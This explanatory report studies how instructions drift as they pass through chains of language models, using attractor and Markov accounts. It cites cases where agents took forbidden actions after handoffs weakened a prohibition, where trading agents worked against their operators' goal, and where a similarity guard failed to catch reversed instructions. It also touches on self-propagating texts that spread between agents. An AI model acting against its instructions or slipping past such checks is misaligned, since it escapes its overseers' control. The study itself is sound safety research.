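# Goal drift when instructions pass through chains of differently trained language models

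## What does it mean for a goal to survive a chain of models?

In many systems, a person gives a large language model a written description of what the system should bring about. The model may then pass this goal to another model as a summary, a plan or an order, and the second model receives only the new text. After several such steps, the model that finally acts works from text that no person wrote. The sequence of model calls is a chain, each step is a hop, and the host model is whichever model reads, rewrites or acts on the text at a given hop. Goal drift is any departure from the original goal, whether in the text or in what a model does.

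Such chains arise when a company builds a pipeline from several vendors' agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as search or a file system. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a product in which an OpenAI GPT model generates a report and Anthropic's Claude gives it a second pass before delivery. Longer chains need a shared way to delegate tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* presents an open protocol that lets agents from different organizations give each other tasks without sharing their internal workings. The foundation says the first stable version came out in March 2026. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) points out that the designer of a cross-vendor pipeline cannot see inside the models, so the text message is the only interface the designer can specify.

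Short instructions can fail even when they pass directly between models from one developer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead Claude agent that at first gave its Claude subagents instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

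The other setting is a single agent that changes models. An agent that runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that drew wide attention in early 2026, has no model of its own. A small set of text files, about 50 KB according to the essay *Personality self-replicators*, distinguishes one such agent from another, and the framework sends those files to a model that somebody else runs. Whoever controls the agent can switch it to any model and provider. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) makes this a design principle, treating identity, memory and code as the agent and the model as a replaceable part. On that view, an agent whose model changes is still the same agent. That may be a sensible way to identify agents, but it leaves open whether the new model, given the old files, will pursue the same goals.

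Suppose, as an invented example, that an archive gives its first agent this instruction:

> Keep the archive index complete. Never delete a file without asking its owner. Report by Friday unless the owner is away.

The instruction has an aim, a prohibition, a deadline and an exception to the deadline. Its 21 words leave open whether the owner must agree or whether a message sent one second before the deletion would count as asking. They also leave open whose absence suspends the report if the files have several owners. The person who wrote the instruction presumably knows the answers. A host model has to guess, and if it writes its guess into the next text, later hosts cannot tell the guess from the original.

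### Wording, meaning and behaviour

Whether this instruction survives depends on whether we mean its wording, its meaning or the behaviour it was intended to produce. The wording survives if the same words reach the end of the chain. The meaning survives if a competent reader of the last text would find the same aim, prohibition, deadline and exception. The intended behaviour survives if the last host model keeps the index complete, asks before deleting and reports on time.

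Any of these can fail while another holds. "Always check with whoever owns a document before removing it" forbids the same thing as the original prohibition, though the two share only the word "a". Removing "Never" from the original leaves the other seven words unchanged but turns the sentence into an instruction to delete files without asking.

In Zeng's experiment, the wording of a message sometimes survived better than its meaning and sometimes worse. Each chain used a single model, which relayed a brief of twelve synthetic facts over six hops. The phrasing score measured whether each fact still appeared in its original wording. The question score measured how well a separate strong model could answer twelve questions from the message alone. When a strong model did the relaying, the phrasing score was as much as 8.3 points below the question score, because the relay had rephrased facts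 without losing them. With a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B), the question score was 3 to 5 points below the phrasing score in three of the five message formats. Zeng takes this as a sign that names and numbers had survived but the relations between them had been lost.

A text can also keep its full meaning and fail to produce the behaviour. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, each with a designer's note of at most 300 characters that stated the rules. Several of these notes were complete but did not reliably get a model through the world until someone reworded them. Keeping the exact wording may not guarantee the behaviour either. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that some simulated trading agents worked against a goal still in their system prompt (the operator's standing instructions)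 after taking over another model's record.

A handoff can keep a rule's content but weaken its force. A host model might pass on the archive's prohibition as "owners should be asked about deletions, a formality that can follow later". This still mentions asking the owners, but it no longer stops the next agent from deleting first. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loss with synthetic office tasks. A reviewer model correctly spotted an obstacle, such as a missing security approval, and a handoff text restated the finding. A separate model call, the executor, then chose an action from that text without seeing the full policy record. The paper distinguishes "semantic availability", meaning that the information is still present, from "operational preservation", meaning that it still restricts what the next agent may do.

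The rate of forbidden actions did not consistently rise with the share of texts that lost the obstacle's binding force. When the handoff deferred the matter to another party, 76.7% of the texts lost that force, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. After repeated compression, which the experiment simulated inside a single model response, 97.2% of the texts lost it, but the executor chose a forbidden action in only 31.9% of cases.

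So good behaviour is weak evidence that the text is sound. If no file comes up for deletion this week, an archive agent that has lost the prohibition behaves like one that still has it. Sun and colleagues also deliberately produced good behaviour from defective texts. When they told the executor to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoff texts remained as defective as before. A later host that received one of those texts without the extra prompt would have little warning.

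The meaning of "goal drift" depends on what researchers choose to measure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, as when a verifying agent keeps rejecting answers that were already good enough. At the archive, an agent would drift in this sense if it kept rechecking the index until Friday had passed, even if nobody had changed the instruction.

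### How to measure survival, and why a score can miss "never"

The simplest measure of wording is overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The archive instruction has 19 distinct words, and the broken version, which drops "Never", has 18, so it scores 18/19, or about 0.95, against the original. The harmless paraphrase of the prohibition scores 1/17, or about 0.06, against the sentence it replaces. The index therefore gives a much higher score to the version that changes the meaning than to the one that preserves it.

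Embedding similarity is meant to do better. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and gives texts with similar content nearby vectors. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*, (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Developers pick a threshold and treat any pair above it as equivalent.

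Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard of this type that a working system used to check whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. The guard flagged any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. All 56 rewrites that changed the meaning scored at least 0.83, so the guard caught none of them. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The guard did worst on changes of quantity and on "must" softened to "should".

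This happens partly because a writer can usually reverse an instruction by adding, dropping or swapping a word, but restating it faithfully in fresh language means replacing nearly everything. In a long text, dropping one "never" is a very small edit. In Frias's material, the natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements about 0.06. Any score that partly follows wording will therefore tend to rate the reversal as the closer text. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) observes that standard notions of semantic similarity rest mainly on topic. A sentence and its negation share a topic, so this also favours the reversal. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences that were identical except that one had "may very well" where the other had "may". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating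 one of them raised it to 0.98.

Embeddings can register negation. When Frias held word overlap constant, the two best of nine encoder set-ups distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well. Given one of each, they would rank the pair correctly 79 to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But word overlap varies in a working chain, and a fixed threshold cannot adjust for it. The corpora were also small, with a single annotator, and the count of 0 in 56 comes from one guard.

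A model acting as judge can check a text by answering a direct question about it. Liu graded notes by asking a multiple-choice question about each fact, with one option for when the note did not contain the answer. For the archive, the question might be whether the agent may delete a file before anyone has asked its owner. If a host has dropped the whole second sentence, the right choice is that the text does not contain the answer; if it has dropped only "never", the right choice is yes. Cosine similarity does not distinguish these two losses, which need different repairs.

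Judges are language models too, and their own training leaves them with weaknesses. Zeng used the same grader throughout, so that a change of grader could not be mistaken for a change of relay. Sun and colleagues had five judge models re-examine 240 handoffs without telling them which condition had produced each. It is harder to judge whether an agent has adopted an idea. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a model score each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 for signs of this, and counted only a 3 as adoption.

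Measuring behaviour requires recording what the model does, such as which action it selects, where it puts the money, or whether it deletes the file. The test must also create the occasion for that behaviour. For example, it must give the archive agent a file it can delete while the file's owner is still unaware.

### Copying and rewriting

Software can copy a text exactly from one host to the next, without any model writing it out again. Anthropic recommends something close to this for its own agents. Subagents save their work to files and pass along a reference, which limits what the engineers call the "game of telephone". Papadopoulos and colleagues also distinguish copying by software from transmission by a model in their work on self-propagating texts, which lead a model to pass them on. In some earlier attacks, a shared memory stored the incoming text verbatim, so the architecture did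 the copying. In their own experiments, an agent had to take up an idea and present it to others.

When software copies the archive instruction, the wording stays the same, so researchers can attribute any difference in what two hosts do with it to the hosts and their surroundings. When each host rewrites the instruction, the text and its reader change together, so their effects are harder to separate. A vendor pipeline mostly rewrites instructions. An OpenClaw agent is copied to a new server, but it can also edit its own files as it works, so its history includes both copying and rewriting. A model asked to repeat a text word for word generates it again, which is usually accurate but never guaranteed to be.

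Exact copying protects only what the text contained when the copying began. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) argues that a cryptographic signature on a message between agents can show that nobody has altered a list of requirements since an agent signed it, but not that the agent extracted the right requirements from the user's request. If the archive's first agent leaves out "never" before signing, every later agent will receive a validly signed order to delete.

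### What "differently trained" covers

Developers train a model in stages, and two models can differ at any of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and corpora differ in language, date and subject. Fine-tuning on examples and feedback then makes it an assistant that follows instructions in a particular way. Safety training, often part of the same stage, shapes what it refuses and where it adds caution. Models also differ in size, the number of adjustable values they contain, though size is a design choice rather than a kind of training. A cautious model might broaden the archive's prohibition, or a small one might lose the exception about absent owners, but these are guesses until someone measures the effects. Two successive versions of one product are generally differently trained, but two copies of a model under different system prompts are not.

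Experiments rarely vary only one of these things. Zeng's strong relay kept at least 97% of the facts after six hops, while the small one kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format, but the two also differed in model family, numerical precision and serving software. This is good evidence that the choice of host matters, but it doesn't show which difference is responsible. Menon and colleagues come closer to isolating one factor when they compare the standard and "thinking" variants of one model.

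### The chain as an experiment

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method for studying this in 1932. One participant reproduces some material, the next works only from that reproduction, and so on. The experimenter can then see which changes accumulate.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied the design to language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. At each hop, the model receives only a fixed task and the previous model's output, so text*ᵢ*₊₁ = LLM(task, text*ᵢ*). They ran chains of 50 hops from each of 20 human-written texts, asking the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length to see whether different starting texts converged on a common form, called an attractor. Rephrasing is the closest of the three tasks to passing on an instruction, because only it asks the model to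 preserve meaning, but none of the four measures would show that the word "never" had been dropped from an instruction.

Each chain used only one of the six models, which varied in size and came from three companies. Such a chain is in effect a line of identical participants, which Bartlett could not have assembled. A mixed chain, whose hops use models with different training, is closer to his original design.

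## Why does repeated rewriting pull texts toward certain forms?

In the simplest model of a chain, each element of a text either survives a hop or disappears for good. If the archive's prohibition has the same probability *p* of surviving each hop, called its per-hop fidelity, it survives *n* hops with probability *pⁿ*. With a fidelity of 0.95, it has a 60% chance of surviving 10 hops and an 8% chance of surviving 50. If the aim, prohibition, deadline and exception all have this fidelity and are lost independently, the chance that all four survive 10 hops is only 13%.

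Small differences in fidelity compound over repeated rewrites. Over the six hops of Zeng's experiment, the strong relay had an average fidelity of at least 0.995 per hop, and the small relay had roughly 0.92 to 0.97. If those rates held for 50 hops, the strong relay would keep at least 78% of the facts and the small relay between 2% and 19%.

The rate of loss probably would not stay constant over a long chain. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a 195-word synthetic news story for 100 hops, and ran the whole chain 100 times. The story contained 26 marked elements, such as names, dates, percentages and hedges. About two-thirds were gone by hop 20, roughly what a fidelity of 0.95 per hop would produce. At that rate, less than one element should have remained at hop 100, but an average of 8.8 remained.

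One reason is that some elements of a text survive rewriting better than others. The name of the city survived in every run, while half of the hedges were gone after a single hop. The fragile elements disappear first, and the average loss then slows because mostly sturdy ones remain. The same element may also become more likely to survive as the text changes. The prompt asked the model to share the important parts with the next agent, and the story shrank to about 50 words. A model that receives only the parts earlier models selected as important has less to cut. Either explanation fits the curve, and both could be true.

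The formula *pⁿ* can't account for what the host models add, even if we give each element its own fidelity or let fidelity change with the hop. When Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a balanced discussion of data privacy that contained no lists, the texts at hop 100 had an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted structures, though nobody had asked for them.

The same paper shows that rewriting can move texts in opposite directions, depending on where they start. Ten short texts presented the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of certainty. On a scale from 0 (heavily hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), they began between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops, their averages all lay within 0.6 points of one another, around 4.4. Deleting hedges from the cautious texts and intensifiers from the confident ones would produce some of this movement, but Ghafouri and Ferrara report that the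 model also added markers of uncertainty to the overconfident texts. In either case, the texts converged on a particular level of certainty, which independent loss would not cause unless it continued until the texts were empty.

### The chain as a Markov process

A small invented example shows how loss and addition together produce a destination. Suppose the only thing we track is whether the archive text makes asking the owner a requirement or a suggestion. At each hop, the host model softens a requirement into a suggestion 10% of the time and hardens a suggestion into a requirement 2% of the time. If *x* is the probability that the current text contains the requirement, the probability after the next hop is

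0.90*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*) = 0.02 + 0.88*x*.

This leaves *x* unchanged when *x* = 0.02/(1 − 0.88), or one-sixth. Each hop multiplies the distance between *x* and one-sixth by 0.88, whether *x* starts above or below one-sixth.

| Hops | Chance of a requirement, if the chain began with one | Chance of a requirement, if it began with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
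| 10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If hosts never hardened a suggestion, the left-hand column would follow 0.9ⁿ and fall to zero. This is the special case of independent loss, in which nothing lost is ever restored. If hosts harden suggestions even occasionally, the chain settles at a level that depends only on the rates of hardening and softening. By hop 50, a reader can infer almost nothing from the text about which version the archive started with.

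Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, describe this for every possible sentence instead of two categories. They fix the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). Together, these determine a transition kernel *P*(*s*′ | *s*), the probability that the model produces sentence *s*′ when it receives sentence *s*. The process is Markov because each call receives only the prompt and the latest sentence, so earlier versions can affect later ones only through that sentence. If *X* lists the probability of each sentence at the start, *XP* lists the probabilities after one hop and *XPⁿ* those after *n* hops.

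Now take two starting distributions, *X* and *Y*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

*D*(*X*‖*Y*) = Σ *X*(*s*) log(*X*(*s*)/*Y*(*s*)),

which measures how strongly, on average, a sentence drawn from *X* counts as evidence for *X* over *Y*. Geng and colleagues use a standard result, that *D*(*XP*‖*YP*) ≤ *D*(*X*‖*Y*). A hop can reduce this evidence or preserve it, but can't increase it, because the host model has only the current text to work from and cannot recover a difference that the text no longer contains. In the archive example, the divergence between the two columns falls from 3.2 after one hop to 0.25 after ten (using natural logarithms).

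The inequality does not imply that all texts end up alike, since a host that copies exactly loses no evidence. A chain converges to one long-run distribution only if it eventually enters the same closed set of texts from every starting point and does not cycle through that set with a fixed period. Geng and colleagues point out that neither condition is guaranteed for a language model. A chain might move freely among faithful paraphrases of "never delete without asking" and never reach paraphrases of "delete first, ask later". It would then have at least two closed sets, and the one it ended in would depend on the starting text, which is the better outcome for anyone relaying an instruction.

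The time it takes for one rule to change into another also matters. If a model turns the first rule into the second only once in a million hops, the texts may eventually converge in theory, but no pipeline will run long enough for that to happen.

### Fixed points, short cycles and long wandering

Geng and colleagues tested repeated rephrasing with three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini, running each model in its own chains. They took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections (books, film scripts and BBC news) and had the models rephrase each sentence 50 times. They ran the chains with both greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same input nearly always gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to probabilities that the settings adjust.

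Under greedy decoding, the chains usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few hops. We should expect this of any nearly deterministic process, because once a text repeats, everything after it repeats too. Which texts repeat depends on the model. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. Llama had introduced a story and removed "we" at the first hop, and the cycle preserved both changes. In an instruction, a similar deletion could remove the word that says who must act.

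Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found the same two-step pattern in eight models over 15 rounds of paraphrasing. They scored each chain by how closely each text matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning an exact match. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and A may be the most probable output when a model has to produce something different from B. As the rounds went on, the models predicted the next text from the current one with growing confidence, and could reconstruct the previous text almost as easily. Polishing, clarifying, making a text more formal, and translating it back and forth produced similar cycles.

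Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, so their procedure was closer to greedy decoding than to free sampling. They also found that the models with the most regular cycles tended to keep more of the meaning. A cycle can therefore protect an instruction if the chain enters it before losing anything important.

With sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. Geng and colleagues extended the GPT-4o-mini runs to 500 hops. The average chain had produced between 24 and 31 distinct sentences by hop 50, depending on the collection, and between 104 and 163 by hop 500. In the last 50 hops, between 66% and 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence they had not produced before.

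Still, most chains kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. Geng and colleagues estimated the transition kernel from the first half of each chain and used it to predict the second half. The kernel roughly predicted how long a chain would take to return to a given sentence. But its long-run distribution predicted the time spent on each sentence somewhat less accurately than the first-half frequencies did. The chains had not settled even after 500 hops.

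In these counts, any change to the text, even a moved comma, makes a new sentence, so they cannot show whether the meaning drifted along the chains. They also come from isolated sentences. When Geng and colleagues relayed whole paragraphs, individual sentences often came back, but exact repeats of a paragraph were uncommon. The archive instruction has three sentences, so a chain might keep returning to one phrasing of the deadline while continuing to vary the prohibition.

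When a model repeatedly rewrites a short text, the pull toward certain forms comes from the model and its prompt, and not simply from making repeated changes. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this in *Mutation Without Variation*, using small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They asked a model, mainly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to make 300 successive changes to a program, and accepted every valid result. They reduced each program to a skeleton that showed only its structure. In 87% of these chains of changes, more than 93% of the changes led back to a skeleton that the chain had already visited. A conventional mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, showed no comparable convergence.

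The prompt in this experiment asked for variation, so the convergence was not a side effect of trying to be faithful. Most of the remaining variation came from swapping small parts, such as "left" for "right", within a familiar structure. This would be awkward for an instruction, because the frame "report by … unless … is away" could stay intact while the day or the person changed. That assumes models treat prose instructions as they treat small programs, which is a guess.

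### Attractor position and strength

Exact repetition is a strict test of convergence, because two texts can differ in every word and still have become equally polite. Perez and colleagues looked for this looser kind of convergence. They ran five chains from each of the 20 starting texts for every model and task, or 1,800 in all. They chose scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments as starting texts to cover a wide range of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Newer models have since replaced all six that they tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B.

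For any one model, task and property, this gives 100 pairs of numbers: the value of the property in the starting text and its value after 50 hops. Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to these pairs:

final = *I* + *s* × initial.

The slope *s* shows how much of the initial difference between two texts remains at the end. Suppose that another 50 hops would act on the final text in the same way. The attractor position *x*\* is then the value that the line leaves unchanged, so *x*\* = *I* + *s* *x*\*, which gives

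*x*\* = *I*/(1 − *s*).

Subtracting this equation from the line gives final − *x*\* = *s*(initial − *x*\*). Each block of 50 hops multiplies the distance from the attractor by *s*, so the distance shrinks toward zero if *s* is between −1 and 1. Attractor strength is 1 − *s*, the share of the distance that one block removes. For example, if *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. A text that starts at −0.5 will on average reach 0.1 after 50 hops and 0.34 after 100.

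The archive example used the same equation for a single hop and for the probability of a requirement. The equation also allows rough comparisons between experiments. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener texts, the gap in certainty between the five more hedged texts and the five more confident ones fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. That implies a slope of about 0.08 and an attractor strength of about 0.92 over 100 hops. The model was released well after those that Perez and colleagues used.

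Perez and colleagues found a slope that implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and property they tested. The attractors were strongest for toxicity, with scores quickly falling to near zero whatever the starting text. Those for positivity, difficulty and length were weaker. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten the texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

The task also clearly affected the strength of attraction, which was greatest when models continued a text, lower when they took inspiration from it, and lowest when they rephrased it. On a scale from 0 to 1, attraction was probably between 0.22 and 0.42 stronger for continuing than for rephrasing. These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attraction for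 every property except length.

The effect was large for one starting text, an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had accused him of lying, which ended in a string of insults. After 50 rounds of "continue", GPT-3.5 produced a eulogy for a dear friend, and after 50 rounds of "take inspiration", a homily on authentic relationships. Rephrasing kept the quarrel, the accusation and the reference to Vietnam, but turned the insults into measured criticism. It also changed a fact. In the original, the veteran denied that the two were friends, but in the rephrased version he said he was ending their friendship.

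Rephrasing is the task most like passing on an instruction, and it has the weakest pull of the three. This is somewhat reassuring for pipelines that ask for a faithful restatement, but less so for pipelines that ask an agent to develop a plan from someone else's notes, since that task is closer to "take inspiration" or "continue".

To see where the attractors come from, Perez and colleagues compared two models with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. The fine-tuned versions had a lower attractor for length and a higher one for difficulty. Fine-tuning also seemed to strengthen the attraction for toxicity and weaken it for difficulty. Perez and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens the attraction where people's preferences are strong and uniform, and moderates it where they vary. They compared only two pairs of models, so this explanation is more a hypothesis than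 a finding. Still, the comparison indicates that the later stages of training can move an attractor as well as change its strength.

The output of the first hop is a poor predictor of the output at the end of a chain. For one starting text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B at the first hop, but by the ninth hop Llama's output was much less toxic than Mistral's.

The straight line is a limited summary. A slope near zero means that a text's starting value does not predict its final value, but the final values may still differ widely. With both Llama models, for example, positivity split into two clusters, and a single attractor position can fall between two clusters, where there are few texts. Chains can also change abruptly. In one Mistral 7B chain on the "continue" task, the number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283 in one hop, and later texts consisted largely of hashtags,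 which Perez and colleagues removed before their main analysis. To check their method, they estimated the attractors from the first 10 hops and compared them with the results at hop 50. The texts had moved in the predicted direction, though the researchers judged this by eye.

### Do chains reveal what a model expects?

Attractor position and strength describe where texts go, and Bayesian iterated learning offers an explanation of why. It comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In this account, each participant receives data *d*, infers a hypothesis *h* about what produced it, and generates new data from that hypothesis for the next participant. Before seeing any data, each participant has a prior *p*(*h*), which is how plausible it finds each hypothesis. After seeing the data, it draws a hypothesis from the posterior *p*(*h* | *d*), which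 is proportional to *p*(*d* | *h*)*p*(*h*).

Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if all participants share the same prior and the same view of how hypotheses produce data, the hypotheses in such a chain converge to the prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) outlines the argument. Suppose the hypotheses at some hop already follow the prior *p*(*h*). Data generated from them then follow *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*)*p*(*h*), and a participant who draws a new hypothesis *h*′ from the posterior produces it with probability Σ *p*(*h*′ | *d*)*p*(*d*), which is again *p*(*h*′). The hypotheses therefore follow the prior at every later hop too, and under mild conditions the chain converges to the prior whatever the first participant saw.

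The result describes a distribution over forms, not a single final form. If a model's prior gives one reading of an instruction a 70% chance and another 30%, a chain that has converged will keep switching between them, with the first appearing 70% of the time. The attractor that Perez and colleagues describe would be a single number for the same chain, the average. They prefer this description partly because it does not require language models to have priors in the sense that people do.

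Zhu and Griffiths used the theorem to find out what GPT-4 expects. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. Software then picked a random age between 1 and the model's answer, and repeated the question with that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. They estimated that the answers reached a stable distribution after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the task, and the results broadly resembled those from people. This tests the theory more cleanly than a telephone game, but it's less like a relay, because software generated the data at every round and the model supplied only a number.

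When GPT-4 repeatedly estimated how often a coin would land heads, its chains moved toward 0% or 100%, as if the model had a built-in assumption that most coins are completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model without this assumption could produce the same result. Suppose the model just repeats the proportion it has just seen. If 7 of 10 flips were heads, it estimates 70%, and the software draws 10 new flips from a coin with that bias. The number of heads fluctuates until it reaches 0 or 10, and then it can never change. Averaged across many chains, the number of heads stays the same, so a chain that starts with 7 heads ends at "always heads" 70% of the time.

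The final distribution depends on the starting value if a model is a mere repeater, but not if it converges to a prior. Cui and Yu varied the starting value and found that GPT-4o-mini behaved much like the mere repeater. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and their distributions did not pile up at both extremes. On life expectancy, all the models converged regardless of the start, so the same model can fit the Bayesian account on one task and not on another.

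The coin example also shows a weakness of attractor strength as a measure. Because the average final value equals the starting value, the fitted line has a slope of 1 and the strength is 0. Yet every chain that began with a mixture of heads and tails has lost that mixture. An analyst who looked only at the slope would wrongly conclude that the chains had preserved their messages.

The Bayesian assumption has some direct support. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models broadly followed Bayes' rule when updating on biased coin flips. Their errors came mostly from poorly calibrated priors, and less from faulty updating. The flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, so examples of somebody ignoring an instruction may likewise outweigh the instruction when both appear in a prompt.

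*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a related convergence when each generation of a model trains on the output of the last. Over ten generations, runs with different random seeds became more alike, though filtering the output for quality slowed this convergence. The paper interprets the common end state as the model's implicit prior over language. However, training changes the model at every step, while passing text through a relay does not change its models, so the speed of convergence in one is weak evidence for the speed in the other.

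### What the accounts predict for an instruction

If losses are independent, the archive instruction should develop gaps. The prohibition or the exception would drop out at some hop without being replaced, and later models would not restore it.

The attractor account instead predicts changes in general properties, such as firmness, tone or length. If firmness has a strong attractor, "never delete" and "please avoid deleting" will end up about equally firm. The account does not predict which files the rule will cover or whom the agent must ask, because a text can keep or lose those details however firm it is.

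Iterated learning models the instruction as data from which the host infers what its author wanted. Where the instruction is explicit, few readings fit, so the host's prior has little effect in any one hop. Where it leaves something open, such as whether the owner must agree, the host chooses among the readings according to how plausible it finds them. Later hosts have little reason to change that choice once it is in the text, so on this account the largest changes should come early and affect whatever the author left unsaid. A single chain would look stable afterwards, and someone would have to run it many times to see that different runs had settled on different rules.

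These predictions can all be right about different parts of one text. An experiment could separate them by starting some chains with "never delete a file without asking its owner" and others with "delete files without asking their owners". Independent loss would leave both groups of chains with no rule. With a shared attractor, or a prior that has had time to take over, both groups would end up with the same rule or the same mixture of rules. If the model's paraphrases of the two rules form separate closed sets, the two groups would keep different rules.

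Perez et al. and Geng et al. started their chains from ordinary prose, so they did not test this. The toxicity result suggests the two sets of chains might not behave symmetrically. Assistants learn to avoid harmful output, so a host may be more likely to add a safeguard to the reckless instruction than to remove one from the careful one. Many people would welcome the added safeguard, but it would still be goal drift, because the archive would end up with a rule its owner did not write.

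## Does mixing differently trained models make drift worse?

A pipeline that changes models partway can lose more of an instruction for two reasons. One model may be a poor relay, in which case replacing it would solve the problem. Or two decent relays may do worse together than either does alone, a risk that testing each model separately would not reveal. Experiments with mixed chains give good reason to worry about poor relays and some reason to worry about bad combinations. In the experiments below, models relayed news and other prose or conversed freely, so the results may not apply to instructions.

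### One weak host

The calculations in this part use invented numbers. Suppose nine hosts in a ten-hop chain each keep the archive's prohibition with probability 0.98, and one host keeps it with probability 0.50. If losses are independent, the prohibition survives with probability 0.98⁹ × 0.50, or about 0.42. The hosts' average fidelity is 0.932, and ten identical hosts with that fidelity would preserve the prohibition with probability 0.932¹⁰, or about 0.49. Unequal hosts always do worse than equal ones with the same average, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Estimating survival from the average score of the models in a mixed pipeline therefore gives too high a figure.

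Still, 0.42 lies between the 0.82 for ten good hosts and the 0.001 for ten bad ones. For a single element, a mixed chain can't do worse than a chain made entirely of its weakest host.

Zeng's single-model chains give a rough idea of how large the effect would be with real models. If the small relay replaced the strong one at one of the six hops, the share of facts kept would fall from 97% to between 90% and 95%, with that hop losing more than the other five combined.

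But a mixed chain can do worse than either model alone when the models are good at keeping different elements. Suppose model A keeps the prohibition with probability 0.99 per hop but the deadline with probability only 0.80, and model B does the reverse. After ten hops of A alone, the prohibition has a 90% chance of surviving and the deadline an 11% chance, so on average 1.01 of the two elements survive. Ten hops of B give the same average. If A and B take turns, each element goes through five hops at 0.99 and five at 0.80, which leaves it a 31% chance of surviving. On average, only 0.62 of the two elements survive.

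If losses are independent, an element that would survive a chain of only model A with probability *a*, and a chain of only model B with probability *b*, survives an alternating chain of the same length with probability √(*ab*). This is never more than (*a* + *b*)/2, so an alternating chain keeps, on average, no more elements than the midpoint between the two single-model chains. Two vendors' models could therefore score the same on a relay test and still combine badly if they preserve different elements.

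### Two pulls on one text

Independent loss leaves out what hosts add. To include that, suppose each model pulls the text toward an attractor, and let *x* be the firmness of the archive's prohibition on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A has its attractor at 0.2 and multiplies the distance from it by 0.5 at each hop. Model B has its attractor at 0.8 and a much weaker pull, multiplying the distance by 0.9:

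A(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5(*x* − 0.2)

B(*x*) = 0.8 + 0.9(*x* − 0.8)

A hop of A followed by a hop of B turns *x* into 0.17 + 0.45*x*. This leaves *x* unchanged when *x* = 0.17/0.55, or about 0.31. From there, A lowers the firmness to 0.25 and B raises it back to 0.31. The firmness keeps alternating between these two values, which are both much closer to A's attractor than to B's because A moves the text a larger fraction of the way to its attractor on each hop.

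If the attractors are *a* and *b* and the slopes are *s* and *t*, the value after each of B's hops settles at

[*t*(1 − *s*)*a* + (1 − *t*)*b*]/(1 − *st*).

This is a weighted average of *a* and *b*. If both slopes lie between 0 and 1, both weights are positive, so the result falls between the two attractors. If a coin toss decides which model handles each hop, the average settles at 0.30, so strict alternation is not essential.

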